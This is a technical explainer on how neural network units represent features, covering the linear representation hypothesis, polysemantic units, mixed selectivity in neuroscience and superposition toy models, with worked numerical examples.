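# Linear feature directions and network units with mixed, sign-dependent responses

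## Units, directions and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want to know what those numbers represent. One common method assigns each concept, such as French text or a positive tone, to a direction in the space of these lists, then interprets each number in terms of those directions. The method has worked well for many concepts, but a single number in a trained network often rises for several unrelated concepts and falls below zero for others, and it usually represents each concept jointly with many other numbers. How much of this behavior a set of directions can describe depends on what the description is required to do.

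### Activations and the functions that shape them

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers it produces for one input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this list specifies a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Each entry, or coordinate, is a unit. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. Researchers usually call a unit inside an MLP layer a neuron.

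An ordinary unit computes its value in two steps. It first forms a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the pre-activation z. It then passes z through a fixed curve, the activation function. Three such functions matter here:

- ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)
- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

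| Pre-activation z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.07 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.93 |

ReLU outputs zero for every negative pre-activation z. GELU can output negative values, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) noted when they introduced it in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, and so can SiLU. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) derives from the formulas that both functions are negative for every negative z and rise back towards zero as z falls past their minimums. SiLU's minimum is about −0.28, near z = −1.28, according to *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Since z = −0.5 and z = −2.5 both give a SiLU output of about −0.19, the output alone does not show how strongly the inputs pushed the unit down.

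Many recent open models have a different kind of neuron, whose activation can be a large negative number. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers, a design from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Each gated neuron in these layers computes two weighted sums, passes one through SiLU and multiplies the result by the other. If the sum passed through SiLU is 4 and the other is −2, the activation is about −7.9.

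MLP layers take their input from the residual stream, a running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as the sum of the original word embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Layers read from and write to the stream linearly, apart from a normalisation step that rescales it. Rotating the whole stream, and the matrices that touch it to match, would therefore change the coordinates without changing the model's behaviour, so the architecture gives little reason to expect single coordinates to be interpretable. MLP neurons can't be rotated in this way, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and so singles out those axes. In practice, the stream's coordinates are not quite arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*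 (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributed this to the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm that normalises its updates coordinate by coordinate.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and that takes a value on each input: 1 or 0 for "is a question", perhaps a whole range for "how positive is the tone". A direction is a vector in activation space, which gives each unit a positive, negative or zero weight. The linear representation hypothesis connects the two. In the form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular, the activation vector h is a sum of directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

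h = f₁·w₁ + f₂·w₂ + …

Here f₁ is the value of the first feature and w₁ is its direction. Only this last step is linear. Whether a text is French depends on its characters in a complicated way, and Elhage and colleagues expected nearly all features to be nonlinear functions of the input. They expected the last step to be linear because each layer begins with weighted sums. A unit in the next layer can therefore pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, and that feature can raise or lower the unit's value. Extracting a feature in some other format would take extra layers.

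The claim that features are directions has a weak form, that some features are linear, and a strong form, that all of them are. Lewis Smith distinguished the two in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. Later evidence has gone against the strong form. For instance, some language models represent days of the week on a circle, which a single direction cannot describe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that single directions approximate sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and other features well.

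The weak form has the opposite problem. It can't be refuted, because whenever a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can answer that it was never one of the "some". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers that used the hypothesis by name in 2025, up from two in 2022, and found that most relied on some version of the weak form. They recommend making the claim about one feature at a time, and specifying the model, layer and set of inputs. These details affect the answer. Studies in their survey found that the relation between a country and its capital is linear in certain models but the relation between a company and its chief executive is not, apparently because countries and their capitals appear together more often in training text. The mathematical arguments for linearity cover only a model's last layer, but probing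 and steering experiments tend to work best in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation for the mismatch.

### Two ways to read the same weights

Take two units, A and B, and two features, "the text is French" and "the text is a question", each worth 1 when present and 0 when absent. Suppose French has the direction (2, −1) and question has the direction (1, 1). Before any activation function, then:

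A = 2·French + 1·question
B = −1·French + 1·question

Each direction is one column of this little block of weights. Reading down the French column shows how the feature spreads over the units: it raises A by 2 and lowers B by 1. Reading along a row shows what one unit responds to. A goes up for French and for questions; B goes up for questions and down for French. A unit that responds to several unrelated features, as both of these do, is polysemantic. (Neuroscientists have a related term, mixed selectivity, for a cell that depends on more than one variable of a task.)

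Now apply a ReLU to each unit:

| Input | A, B before ReLU | A, B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| French statement | 2, −1 | 2, 0 |
| English question | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| French question | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

Unit B is zero for a French question because both of its features are present and their effects cancel. Someone who looked only at B could not tell a French question from an English statement. Looking at both units removes the ambiguity, because every input gives a different pair of numbers, with or without the ReLU.

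A layer can have polysemantic units even when it has enough dimensions for all its features. One explanation for these units is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation is enough to produce them. If two features have one unit each, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

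### Four tests of a linear description

Someone who says that a linear direction "describes" a unit or a feature is making at least one of four claims, and each claim needs its own test.

*Additivity* means that a unit's response is a weighted sum of named features. If the residual stream is such a sum, then so is the pre-activation of every unit that reads from it, ignoring normalisation, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. The activation function can break additivity. In the table, the responses after the ReLU to a French statement and to an English question add up to (3, 1), but the response to a French question is (3, 0). Adding a third feature, "French question", with direction (0, −1) makes the sum correct again. This is legitimate, but any response can be written as a sum if every combination of the old features gets its own new feature, so a claim of additivity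 means little until someone has listed the features.

*Readability* means that some direction across units recovers the feature. Researchers usually test it by training a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression, to predict a named feature from activations. A feature can be readable even when additivity fails. After the ReLU, B's response is no longer a sum of the two original features, but A − B is still 2 or more for French texts and 0 for English ones, and A + 2B is 3 for questions and at most 2 for statements. One cut-off on each combination therefore sorts all four inputs correctly.

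A linear readout can also fail to recover features that are stored additively. A unit that stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂ equals zero both when neither feature is present and when both are. Shi and colleagues show that if the two features are independent and equally common, the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each, however rare they are. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that there is a general gap between linear and nonlinear readout. For a layer that stores m features, of which at most k are active on any input, a number of units proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough if the readout can be nonlinear. With linear probes, the number must grow almost with the square of k.

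Garg and colleagues also distinguish a feature's direction from the vector used to read its value. In the two-unit example, (A − B)/3 gives the value of French exactly before the ReLU, so the reading vector is (1/3, −1/3). It does not point along French's own direction, (2, −1), because it has to give zero for the question direction. A probe that used (2, −1) would also pick up some of "question".

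*Stability* means that the direction keeps its meaning across contexts. A good score on one set of inputs is not enough to show this. The survey by Lee and colleagues includes an early example from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. If relations are fixed directions, simple addition should solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The accuracy of the GloVe embeddings on such analogies was reportedly 75% on the usual tests. It fell below 30% on a larger and more varied test.

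OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for distinguishing black discs from white ones in its activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" one turn later. The direction that separates mine from yours therefore keeps its meaning throughout the game, but labelling it "black" would be correct only when black is about to move.

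The test for *use* is whether changing activations along the direction changes the network's behaviour as predicted. Researchers check this by adding a multiple of the direction while the network runs (steering) or by removing the direction from the activations. A feature can pass the other three tests and fail this one. Suppose the next layer takes only the quantity (A + 2B)/3 from the two units before the ReLU, which is the value of "question". "French" is still additive and perfectly readable in every context. But adding its direction (2, −1) changes the quantity by (2 − 2)/3 = 0, so the network carries the information and never acts on it. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and treat probes as evidence for formation only.

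A successful probe does not supply the right vector for a steering experiment. Pushing the units by (1, −1), along the vector that reads French, raises the reading for French by two thirds but also lowers the reading for question by one third. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that feature directions and probes are different kinds of mathematical object, although computers store them in the same form. If a change of measurement scale doubles A's numbers, French's direction becomes (4, −1), but its reading vector has to become (1/6, −1/3) to give the same answers. They extend their criticism to steering itself. In a well-known study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues added a vector to activations in one experiment and removed its direction in another, and reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. The length of the vector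 affects only the first experiment.

A steering vector also need not match any feature that another method finds. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds activations from a few of them at a time. The dictionary entry for the intended concept was among the top 20 components at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The mismatch may be due to the dictionary as much as to the vectors. Either way, a steering vector's label describes its intended effect, and showing that the vector matches a named feature takes separate evidence.

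## Mixed selectivity and its two forms

Mixed selectivity, in which a single neuron's response depends on more than one task variable, is common in many areas of the brain. Neuroscientists distinguish neurons whose response is a weighted sum of the variables from neurons whose response is not. This distinction is the additivity test applied to individual neurons.

### Sums and interactions

Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, illustrate mixed selectivity with an animal that hears a tone and goes left or right depending on its pitch. In some blocks of trials, a correct left choice earns the larger reward, and in others a correct right choice does. A neuron with pure selectivity might respond only to the pitch, while a neuron with mixed selectivity responds to both the pitch and the reward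 context. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, add that the variables must be statistically independent and that the neuron must respond consistently to each combination of them. If pitch and context were correlated, a neuron that responded only to pitch would appear to respond to context too.

Write x for the pitch and s for the context, and let each be +1 or −1. Any set of average responses to the four combinations then has the form

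r = a + b·x + c·s + d·x·s

The last term is the interaction. If d is zero while b and c are not, the neuron has linear mixed selectivity, and switching x from −1 to +1 changes the response by 2b in either context. If d is not zero, the mixed selectivity is nonlinear, and the same switch changes the response by 2(b + d) in one context and by 2(b − d) in the other. When |d| > |b|, the switch raises the response in one context and lowers it in the other.

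Tye and colleagues suggest a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise as an example of linear mixing. They associate nonlinear mixing with cases where context changes what a cue means, such as when a mouse may avoid an unfamiliar berry until it smells that berry on another mouse's breath. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), however, reserves the term "mixed selectivity" for the nonlinear form, because the linear form lacks the nonlinear form's computational advantages.

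### Two small units

Two units that depend on x and s show how interactions arise and how a researcher can miss them:

| x | s | x·s | ReLU(x + s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The unit r = x·s responds only to the interaction between x and s, so it rises with x when s is +1 and falls by the same amount when s is −1. Anyone who knows s can calculate x exactly, as r·s. But if the four combinations of x and s are equally common, the overall correlation between r and x is zero, and a researcher who pooled the data would conclude that the unit is unrelated to x. A linear probe that receives both r and s also cannot recover x, because that requires multiplying them and the probe can only compute a weighted sum.

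That zero depends on the balance of the data. If s is +1 on 90% of inputs, the correlation between r and x is 0.8, and a probe that takes the sign of r as its estimate of x is right 90% of the time. It is also wrong on every input where s is −1. (Some directions for truth in language models reverse with context in a similar way.)

The unit ReLU(x + s) contains no multiplication. Its pre-activation is a plain sum of the two variables, but the ReLU replaces −2 with 0, and on these four inputs the result is

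ReLU(x + s) = (1 + x + s + x·s)/2

The interaction has the same weight as x and s, and it accounts for a third of the variance in the response. The best additive approximation, (1 + x + s)/2, is off by half a unit on every input. Tye and colleagues describe the same mechanism in biological neurons, where the ordinary relation between input current and firing rate is nonlinear enough to produce an interaction. Dendrites and synapses can add further nonlinearities.

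Whether a unit's mixing is linear or nonlinear depends on its weights, the constant added to its pre-activation, and the range of its inputs. Adding a constant of 2 keeps the pre-activation from falling below zero, so the output is x + s + 2 and the mixing is linear. With a constant of 1, the outputs are 3, 1, 1 and 0. The mixing is then nonlinear, but the interaction accounts for only about 5% of the variance. A unit that is linear over one range of inputs might become nonlinear over a wider range that pushes it below its threshold.

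Gated neurons produce interactions more directly, because they multiply two terms. Suppose the sum that passes through SiLU is 4s and the other sum is x. The activation is then about 3.93x when s is +1 and −0.07x when s is −1, which can be written as 1.93x + 2.00x·s. The interaction is slightly larger than the effect of x itself, and it mainly lets s switch the response to x on and off.

### What interactions add to a linear readout

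Nonlinear mixing makes single units harder to interpret, but it can make a population easier for a linear classifier to use. Such a classifier compares a weighted sum with a threshold. There are 16 ways to sort the four combinations of x and s into two groups, and a linear classifier can produce 14 of them from x and s alone. It cannot separate the cases where x and s match from the cases where they differ, whichever group gets which label. An animal faces this problem when it has to accept picture A′ after A and picture B′ after B, but reject the other two pairings.

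Adding either unit from the table makes all 16 sortings possible. For instance, 2·ReLU(x + s) − x − s equals 2 when the variables match and 0 when they differ. Kaufman and colleagues and Tye and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each combination is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If every neuron has pure or linear mixed selectivity, the four points lie in a plane and form a rectangle or another parallelogram. If a neuron with an interaction is added, the points form a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can divide its corners in any way.

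The flat arrangement also has the advantage that a decoder trained in one context works in the other without retraining, because the direction that codes for pitch is the same in both contexts when all neurons mix linearly. Kaufman and colleagues call this cross-condition generalization, and it is another form of the stability test. Interactions between variables weaken it because they make each variable's effect depend on the others.

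### Dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for such extra dimensions in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, a region associated with flexible behaviour. In each trial, a monkey saw two objects in succession, held them in memory, and then took a recognition or recall test. Twelve ordered pairs of objects and two kinds of test made 24 conditions. The researchers had not recorded all the neurons at the same time, so they combined separate recordings into artificial patterns of population activity.

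The dimensionality of noisy data is difficult to measure because noise spreads the points in every direction. Rigotti and colleagues instead estimated how many labellings of 24 conditions a linear classifier could learn from the responses and then reproduce on trials left out of its training. Each labelling gives every condition a 0 or a 1, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible labellings. If the classifier can reproduce N of them, the estimated dimensionality is log₂ N, which can be at most 24.

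During the delay after the second object, the estimated number of dimensions rose to about 24 as more neurons were included. It stayed below 8 for simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same level of noise. Pure selectivity allows at most seven dimensions, with three from the four possible first objects, three from the second objects, and one from the kind of test. Linear mixing has the same limit, so most of the 24 dimensions must come from interactions between these variables.

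The maximum of 24 was partly an extrapolation, however, because the estimate reached it only after the researchers enlarged the population beyond the neurons they had recorded. They made each additional neuron by relabelling the objects for a real one, so that its response to object A, for example, became its response to object B. They checked that this added no artificial dimensions, but the extrapolation still depends on the assumption that a larger sample of real neurons would include these relabelled response patterns.

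Rigotti and colleagues also ruled out a simpler source of high dimensionality, in which each neuron responds to a single condition and ignores the other 23, because the neurons typically responded to many conditions. They then altered the data so that each neuron's average response was the same for recall and recognition. Each neuron now appeared unselective for the kind of test, like the unit x·s, but a decoder could still identify the test from the whole population. The decoder had to use differences between individual conditions, because no single linear boundary can perfectly separate two groups of patterns that have the same average.

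The monkeys' mistakes provide some evidence about what the interactions are for. In the recall task, the researchers compared correct and incorrect trials for 121 neurons. The estimated dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and much lower on errors, although a decoder could identify both objects equally well in either case. This gap in dimensionality remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part. So the interactions were weaker when the monkeys failed. The researchers did not change the neurons' activity, so this correlation does not establish that the monkeys used the interactions to perform the task.

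### When mixing makes stimuli harder to recover

A population of neurons can support every classification without representing each stimulus precisely. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2014), Orhan and Ma analysed neurons that respond to two stimuli at once and found that several forms of mixing, including simple linear mixing, made the separate stimuli harder to recover. They measured accuracy with Fisher information, which limits how precisely any unbiased method can estimate a stimulus from noisy responses.

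Two neurons are enough to reproduce the problem. Call the stimuli u and v, and suppose that each neuron's response includes independent noise with a variance of 1:

r₁ = 0.8u + 0.6v
r₂ = 0.6u + 0.8v

To recover u, a decoder has to cancel v, which it can do by calculating (0.8r₁ − 0.6r₂)/0.28. Dividing by such a small number magnifies the noise, so the variance of the estimate is about 12.8, compared with 1 if each stimulus had its own neuron. Flipping the sign of v in r₂ gives r₂ = 0.6u − 0.8v. Both neurons still mix both stimuli, with weights of the same size, but the decoder can now recover u as 0.8r₁ + 0.6r₂, with a variance of 1.

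Orhan and Ma also conclude that, in general, mixing is harmless when different neurons mix the stimuli in complementary ways. They found varied solutions for populations of 16 neurons, with either independent or partly shared noise. Random mixing also performed very well, especially in large populations. Because Fisher information is a local measure, their condition applies near a given pair of stimulus values, and the right mixture may differ for other values.

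This is compatible with the prefrontal result because the two studies measured different things. Rigotti and colleagues counted the ways a classifier could group 24 separate conditions, whereas Orhan and Ma asked how precisely noisy responses determine two continuous quantities. Variety among neurons matters in both. If all neurons weight two stimuli similarly, the stimuli become hard to separate. As Kaufman and colleagues point out, if every neuron has the same nonlinear component, adding neurons does not add dimensions.

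It is less clear how nonlinear mixing affects reliability. Johnston and colleagues (2020) found that populations with nonlinear mixed selectivity produced many fewer decoding errors than populations without it, even with equal numbers of spikes. But Rigotti and colleagues argue that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to variation unrelated to the task, and Kaufman and colleagues warn that small changes in firing can correspond to very different encodings. They add that the wider spacing between points can help some decoders, such as one that picks the nearest known pattern. Artificial networks usually have no trial-to-trial noise, but activity from features that a probe ignores can have a similar effect.

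### Whether added features restore linearity

Whether a unit has mixed selectivity depends on which variables we treat as features. If x·s is a feature in its own right, the unit r = x·s has pure selectivity for it, and ReLU(x + s) is a weighted sum of x, s, x·s and a constant, so neither description needs an interaction term. Kaufman and colleagues make this point with a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. The neuron has mixed selectivity for those two variables, but might count as unmixed if the experimenter uses the value of the action as the variable. Whether a neuron mixes linearly or nonlinearly also depends on the choice of variables.

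That dependence may be one reason reports on the brain disagree. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* states that experiments have found only marginal linear mixing, while Kaufman and colleagues cite linearly mixed representations in several areas. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both regions. The studies also differ in their tasks and statistical methods, so the choice of variables is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

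Sometimes the new feature is meaningful in its own right. In OthelloGPT, let x be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then x·s is +1 for "my disc" and −1 for "your disc". The feature that the linear probes read well is therefore an interaction between disc colour and player to move.

But adding features can always restore linearity on a finite set of conditions. With n binary variables there are 2ⁿ conditions. The variables and all their products (pairs, triples and so on) make 2ⁿ − 1 terms. Adding a constant gives one coefficient per condition, so some choice of coefficients will match any set of responses, even random numbers. Ten variables give 1,023 terms, consisting of the ten variables, 45 pairs and 968 products of three or more. This full description can't predict the response to a condition left out of the fit, because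 the responses to the other 1,023 conditions are compatible with any value for it.

A shorter list of variables makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Ten variables, their 45 pairs and a constant need only 56 coefficients, so a researcher can estimate them from some of the conditions and check the predictions on the rest. A longer list could also be informative if the researcher fixed it before seeing the unit's responses, perhaps using features that had already explained other units, and did not refit the coefficients to each new condition.

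Networks cannot make every interaction available. Tye and colleagues argue that a simple circuit would need a combinatorially large number of neurons to encode all possible mixtures at once. They propose that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables to mix at a given moment. For artificial networks, Shi and colleagues review a related theoretical result about certain families of tasks with yes-or-no inputs. A network that can compute every task in such a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Researchers therefore have to test which interactions a trained network computes, because a description that allows all of them does not identify which ones those are.

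Renaming an interaction as a feature also leaves the geometry of the responses unchanged. Kaufman and colleagues note that the dimensionality of a population does not depend on the variables used to describe each neuron, although it does depend on how the experimenter groups trials into conditions. If three units respond to x, s and x·s, the responses to the four combinations of x and s form a tetrahedron, whether a researcher describes them with two features and an interaction or with three features. Calling the interaction a feature makes the responses linear but lengthens the list of features. The claim that a unit is linear in its features is therefore informative only if that list is short compared with the number of conditions, or if it was fixed in advance.

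### Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity

Some interpretability researchers use "mixed selectivity" differently from neuroscientists. *Identifying interpretable visual features in artificial and biological neural systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to neurons that represent multiple unrelated features, which is what polysemanticity usually means. A unit can be polysemantic without having nonlinear mixed selectivity, and vice versa. In the Othello example, a unit that equals x·s has nonlinear mixed selectivity for disc colour and player to move, but it has one clear meaning, "mine or yours". The earlier unit that responds to French and to questions is polysemantic, but it mixes the two linearly before its activation function.

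The evidence for the two properties also differs. Experimenters studying mixed selectivity choose the variables and present all their combinations. Researchers looking for polysemantic units usually start from ordinary data, where unrelated features may seldom occur together. If two independent features each appear on 1% of inputs, both appear on only one input in 10,000. Researchers can then show that a unit responds to each feature but not whether it adds them or combines them in some other way. To find that out, they need inputs designed to contain both. This rarity also makes superposition workable, because features interfere less often when they seldom appear together.

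## How superposition produces units with several meanings

In 2017, researchers visualising the neurons of an image network found one that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), their work helped popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons. Superposition can explain such a neuron. On this account, its pre-activation is an ordinary weighted sum of features, and the mixture is odd because the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions therefore overlap, so a readout along one also picks up part of the others, which researchers call interference.

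### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition by training small networks on artificial data, so that they knew the features in advance. Each input is a list x of n features. A feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with only m entries and then rebuilds it:

h = W·x
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. To estimate that feature, the readout projects h onto the same direction, adds a constant bᵢ and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

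loss = Σ Iᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

For comparison, the researchers trained the same network without the ReLU. It kept only the m most important features and gave each its own dimension, however sparse the features were. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. It first placed features in antipodal pairs, which lie on the same line and point in opposite directions, and then used more elaborate arrangements at higher sparsity.

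Sparsity matters because it lets the ReLU remove some of the interference between features. If features are rare enough, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one, so interference appears only as false readings of absent features. The ReLU sets negative false readings to zero, so they add no error on these inputs. A slightly negative bias b also removes small positive readings. Without the ReLU, negative errors increase the loss as much as positive ones, and storing an extra feature never gives a net reduction in loss.

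### Two features in one unit

The unit h = f₁ − f₂, from the discussion of readability, is the smallest antipodal pair. Its value is positive for one feature and negative for another that may have nothing to do with it. Suppose that the features are independent, and that each equals 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest:

| Active features | Share of inputs | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
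|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| f₁ only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| f₂ only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except on the 0.25% of inputs that contain both. This readout explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear estimate of f₁, 0.05 + 0.5h, explains only half. A linear estimate must fall as much when h goes from 0 to −1 as it rises when h goes from 0 to 1, even though f₁ is absent at h = −1 and almost always absent at h = 0.

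A linear classifier does much better on the same unit. If it classifies f₁ as present whenever h is above 0.5, it is correct on 99.75% of inputs, because the cut-off is a nonlinear step. So a probe that predicts the value of f₁ may appear to fail even when a probe that only detects whether f₁ is present succeeds.

The antipodal pair's total squared error averages 0.005 per input, compared with 0.05 if the unit stored f₁ alone and the readout always guessed 0 for f₂. The pair is the better choice whenever each feature is present on less than half of inputs, or less than a third if the readout guesses f₂'s average value instead of 0.

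*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends this comparison to layers that already give one dimension to each of m features. Placing another feature opposite an existing one has a benefit proportional to how often the new feature occurs, while the harm depends on how often the two occur together. For rare, independent features, the harm is roughly the square of the benefit, so a layer without superposition is never optimal.

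Importance also affects which features share dimensions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) found the best way to allocate dimensions to features in a different toy model, built on quadratic functions. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, which is high when most of the variation comes from rare, extreme values, is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A yes-or-no feature qualifies if it is present on fewer than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%. At 5%, the kurtosis is about 18, and the network gives the most important features their own dimensions, lets features share if they are up to about 8.5 times less important than the cutoff for a dedicated dimension, and drops the rest.

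Common features can produce a less useful kind of polysemantic unit. Shi and colleagues cite Tom McGrath's exact calculation for two features in one dimension, in a version of the model without the constant b. When both features are important and neither is sparse, the two weights can settle near 0.71. The unit's value then rises for either feature and does not show which one caused the rise.

### Five features in two units

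When Elhage and colleagues gave their network five equally important features, two dimensions and an activity of 5% per feature, the directions formed a regular pentagon. With directions of length 1 and the first of them along unit 1, the weights are:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1 responds to all five features, positively to three and negatively to two. Unlike with the antipodal pair, its sign therefore doesn't identify which feature is active. A value of 0.31 could mean that B or E is fully active, or that A is weakly active. Unit 2's value distinguishes these cases, because it would be 0.95 for B, −0.95 for E and 0 for A.

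Suppose only A is active, with a value of 1. Projecting h onto the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative values but leaves false readings of 0.31 for B and E. Adding a constant of −0.31 would remove those too, but it would reduce the reading for A to 0.69 and erase A whenever its value was below 0.31. The trained networks used a slightly negative constant and made the directions longer to compensate.

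Without the ReLU, the pentagon has no advantage over keeping two features and discarding three. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear readout can explain at most a fraction of their total variance equal to the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, even if it uses vectors other than the feature directions. Here that limit is two fifths, which the layer would also reach by keeping only two features. So although h is exactly a weighted sum of the features and passes the additivity test, estimating their values accurately requires a nonlinear step.

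Explained variance is a strict measure for rare features, however. A feature present on 1% of inputs has a variance of about 0.01, so a readout that is off by 0.1 on every input explains none of it, even though a cut-off at 0.5 would always correctly identify whether the feature is present. A linear readout can therefore still be useful for many sparse features if the layer is wide enough, as Garg and colleagues found.

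Other numbers of features produce other shapes. Elhage and colleagues calculated the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives. For directions of length 1, this is one divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the directions, including its own. In the pentagon, it is 1/(1 + 2·0.31² + 2·0.81²), or 2/5. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and a few other values. They thought this geometry might be partly specific to their model. When they made one of the five pentagon features more common, the other directions moved away from it, and when they made it rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs. A unit's weights for one feature can therefore depend on how common another feature is.

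No readout can distinguish inputs that are represented by the same point. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues represent red, green and blue by three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Equal amounts of the three cancel, so a dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same point as a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3). If no input contains more than two of the colours, every point has a single meaning. The ReLU readout is still inaccurate for pairs. For full red and full green, it correctly gives zero for blue but only half the true values for red and green.

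For larger layers, Ivanitskiy and colleagues asked only whether the readout identifies the right set of active features. With d units, n features and well-spread directions, the readout succeeds on almost all random inputs when the average number of active features is at most on the order of d/log n. It is guaranteed to succeed on every input only when up to about √d features are active.

### Correlated features

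These results assume that features occur independently, but words in real text do not. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. In their networks, interference can improve the estimates. For example, "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas", and the higher estimate is often right because the two words often appear together. If two words always occur together, a linear readout can recover both perfectly from one dimension.

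Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear superposition, in which a linear readout recovers a feature to a chosen accuracy, from nonlinear superposition, in which only a nonlinear readout does. In one experiment, they used 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, like those between months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle and relied on helpful interference. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs and relied on the ReLU, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the linear solution because that solution needs smaller weights.

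The two kinds of superposition should produce different kinds of units. Helpful interference gives related words similar directions, so a unit that responds to one will tend to respond to the others in the same way. Antipodal pairs work best for features that rarely occur together. If animal faces and cars seldom appear in the same image, they are good candidates for opposite directions on one line. A unit may therefore be explained as a weighted sum of two features even if they are unrelated.

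### Evidence from other networks

The toy model applies no activation function to h, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. If the pentagon turns by 18 degrees, unit 1's weights become 0.95, 0, −0.95, −0.59 and 0.59. Unit 1 no longer responds to B, but the network behaves exactly as before.

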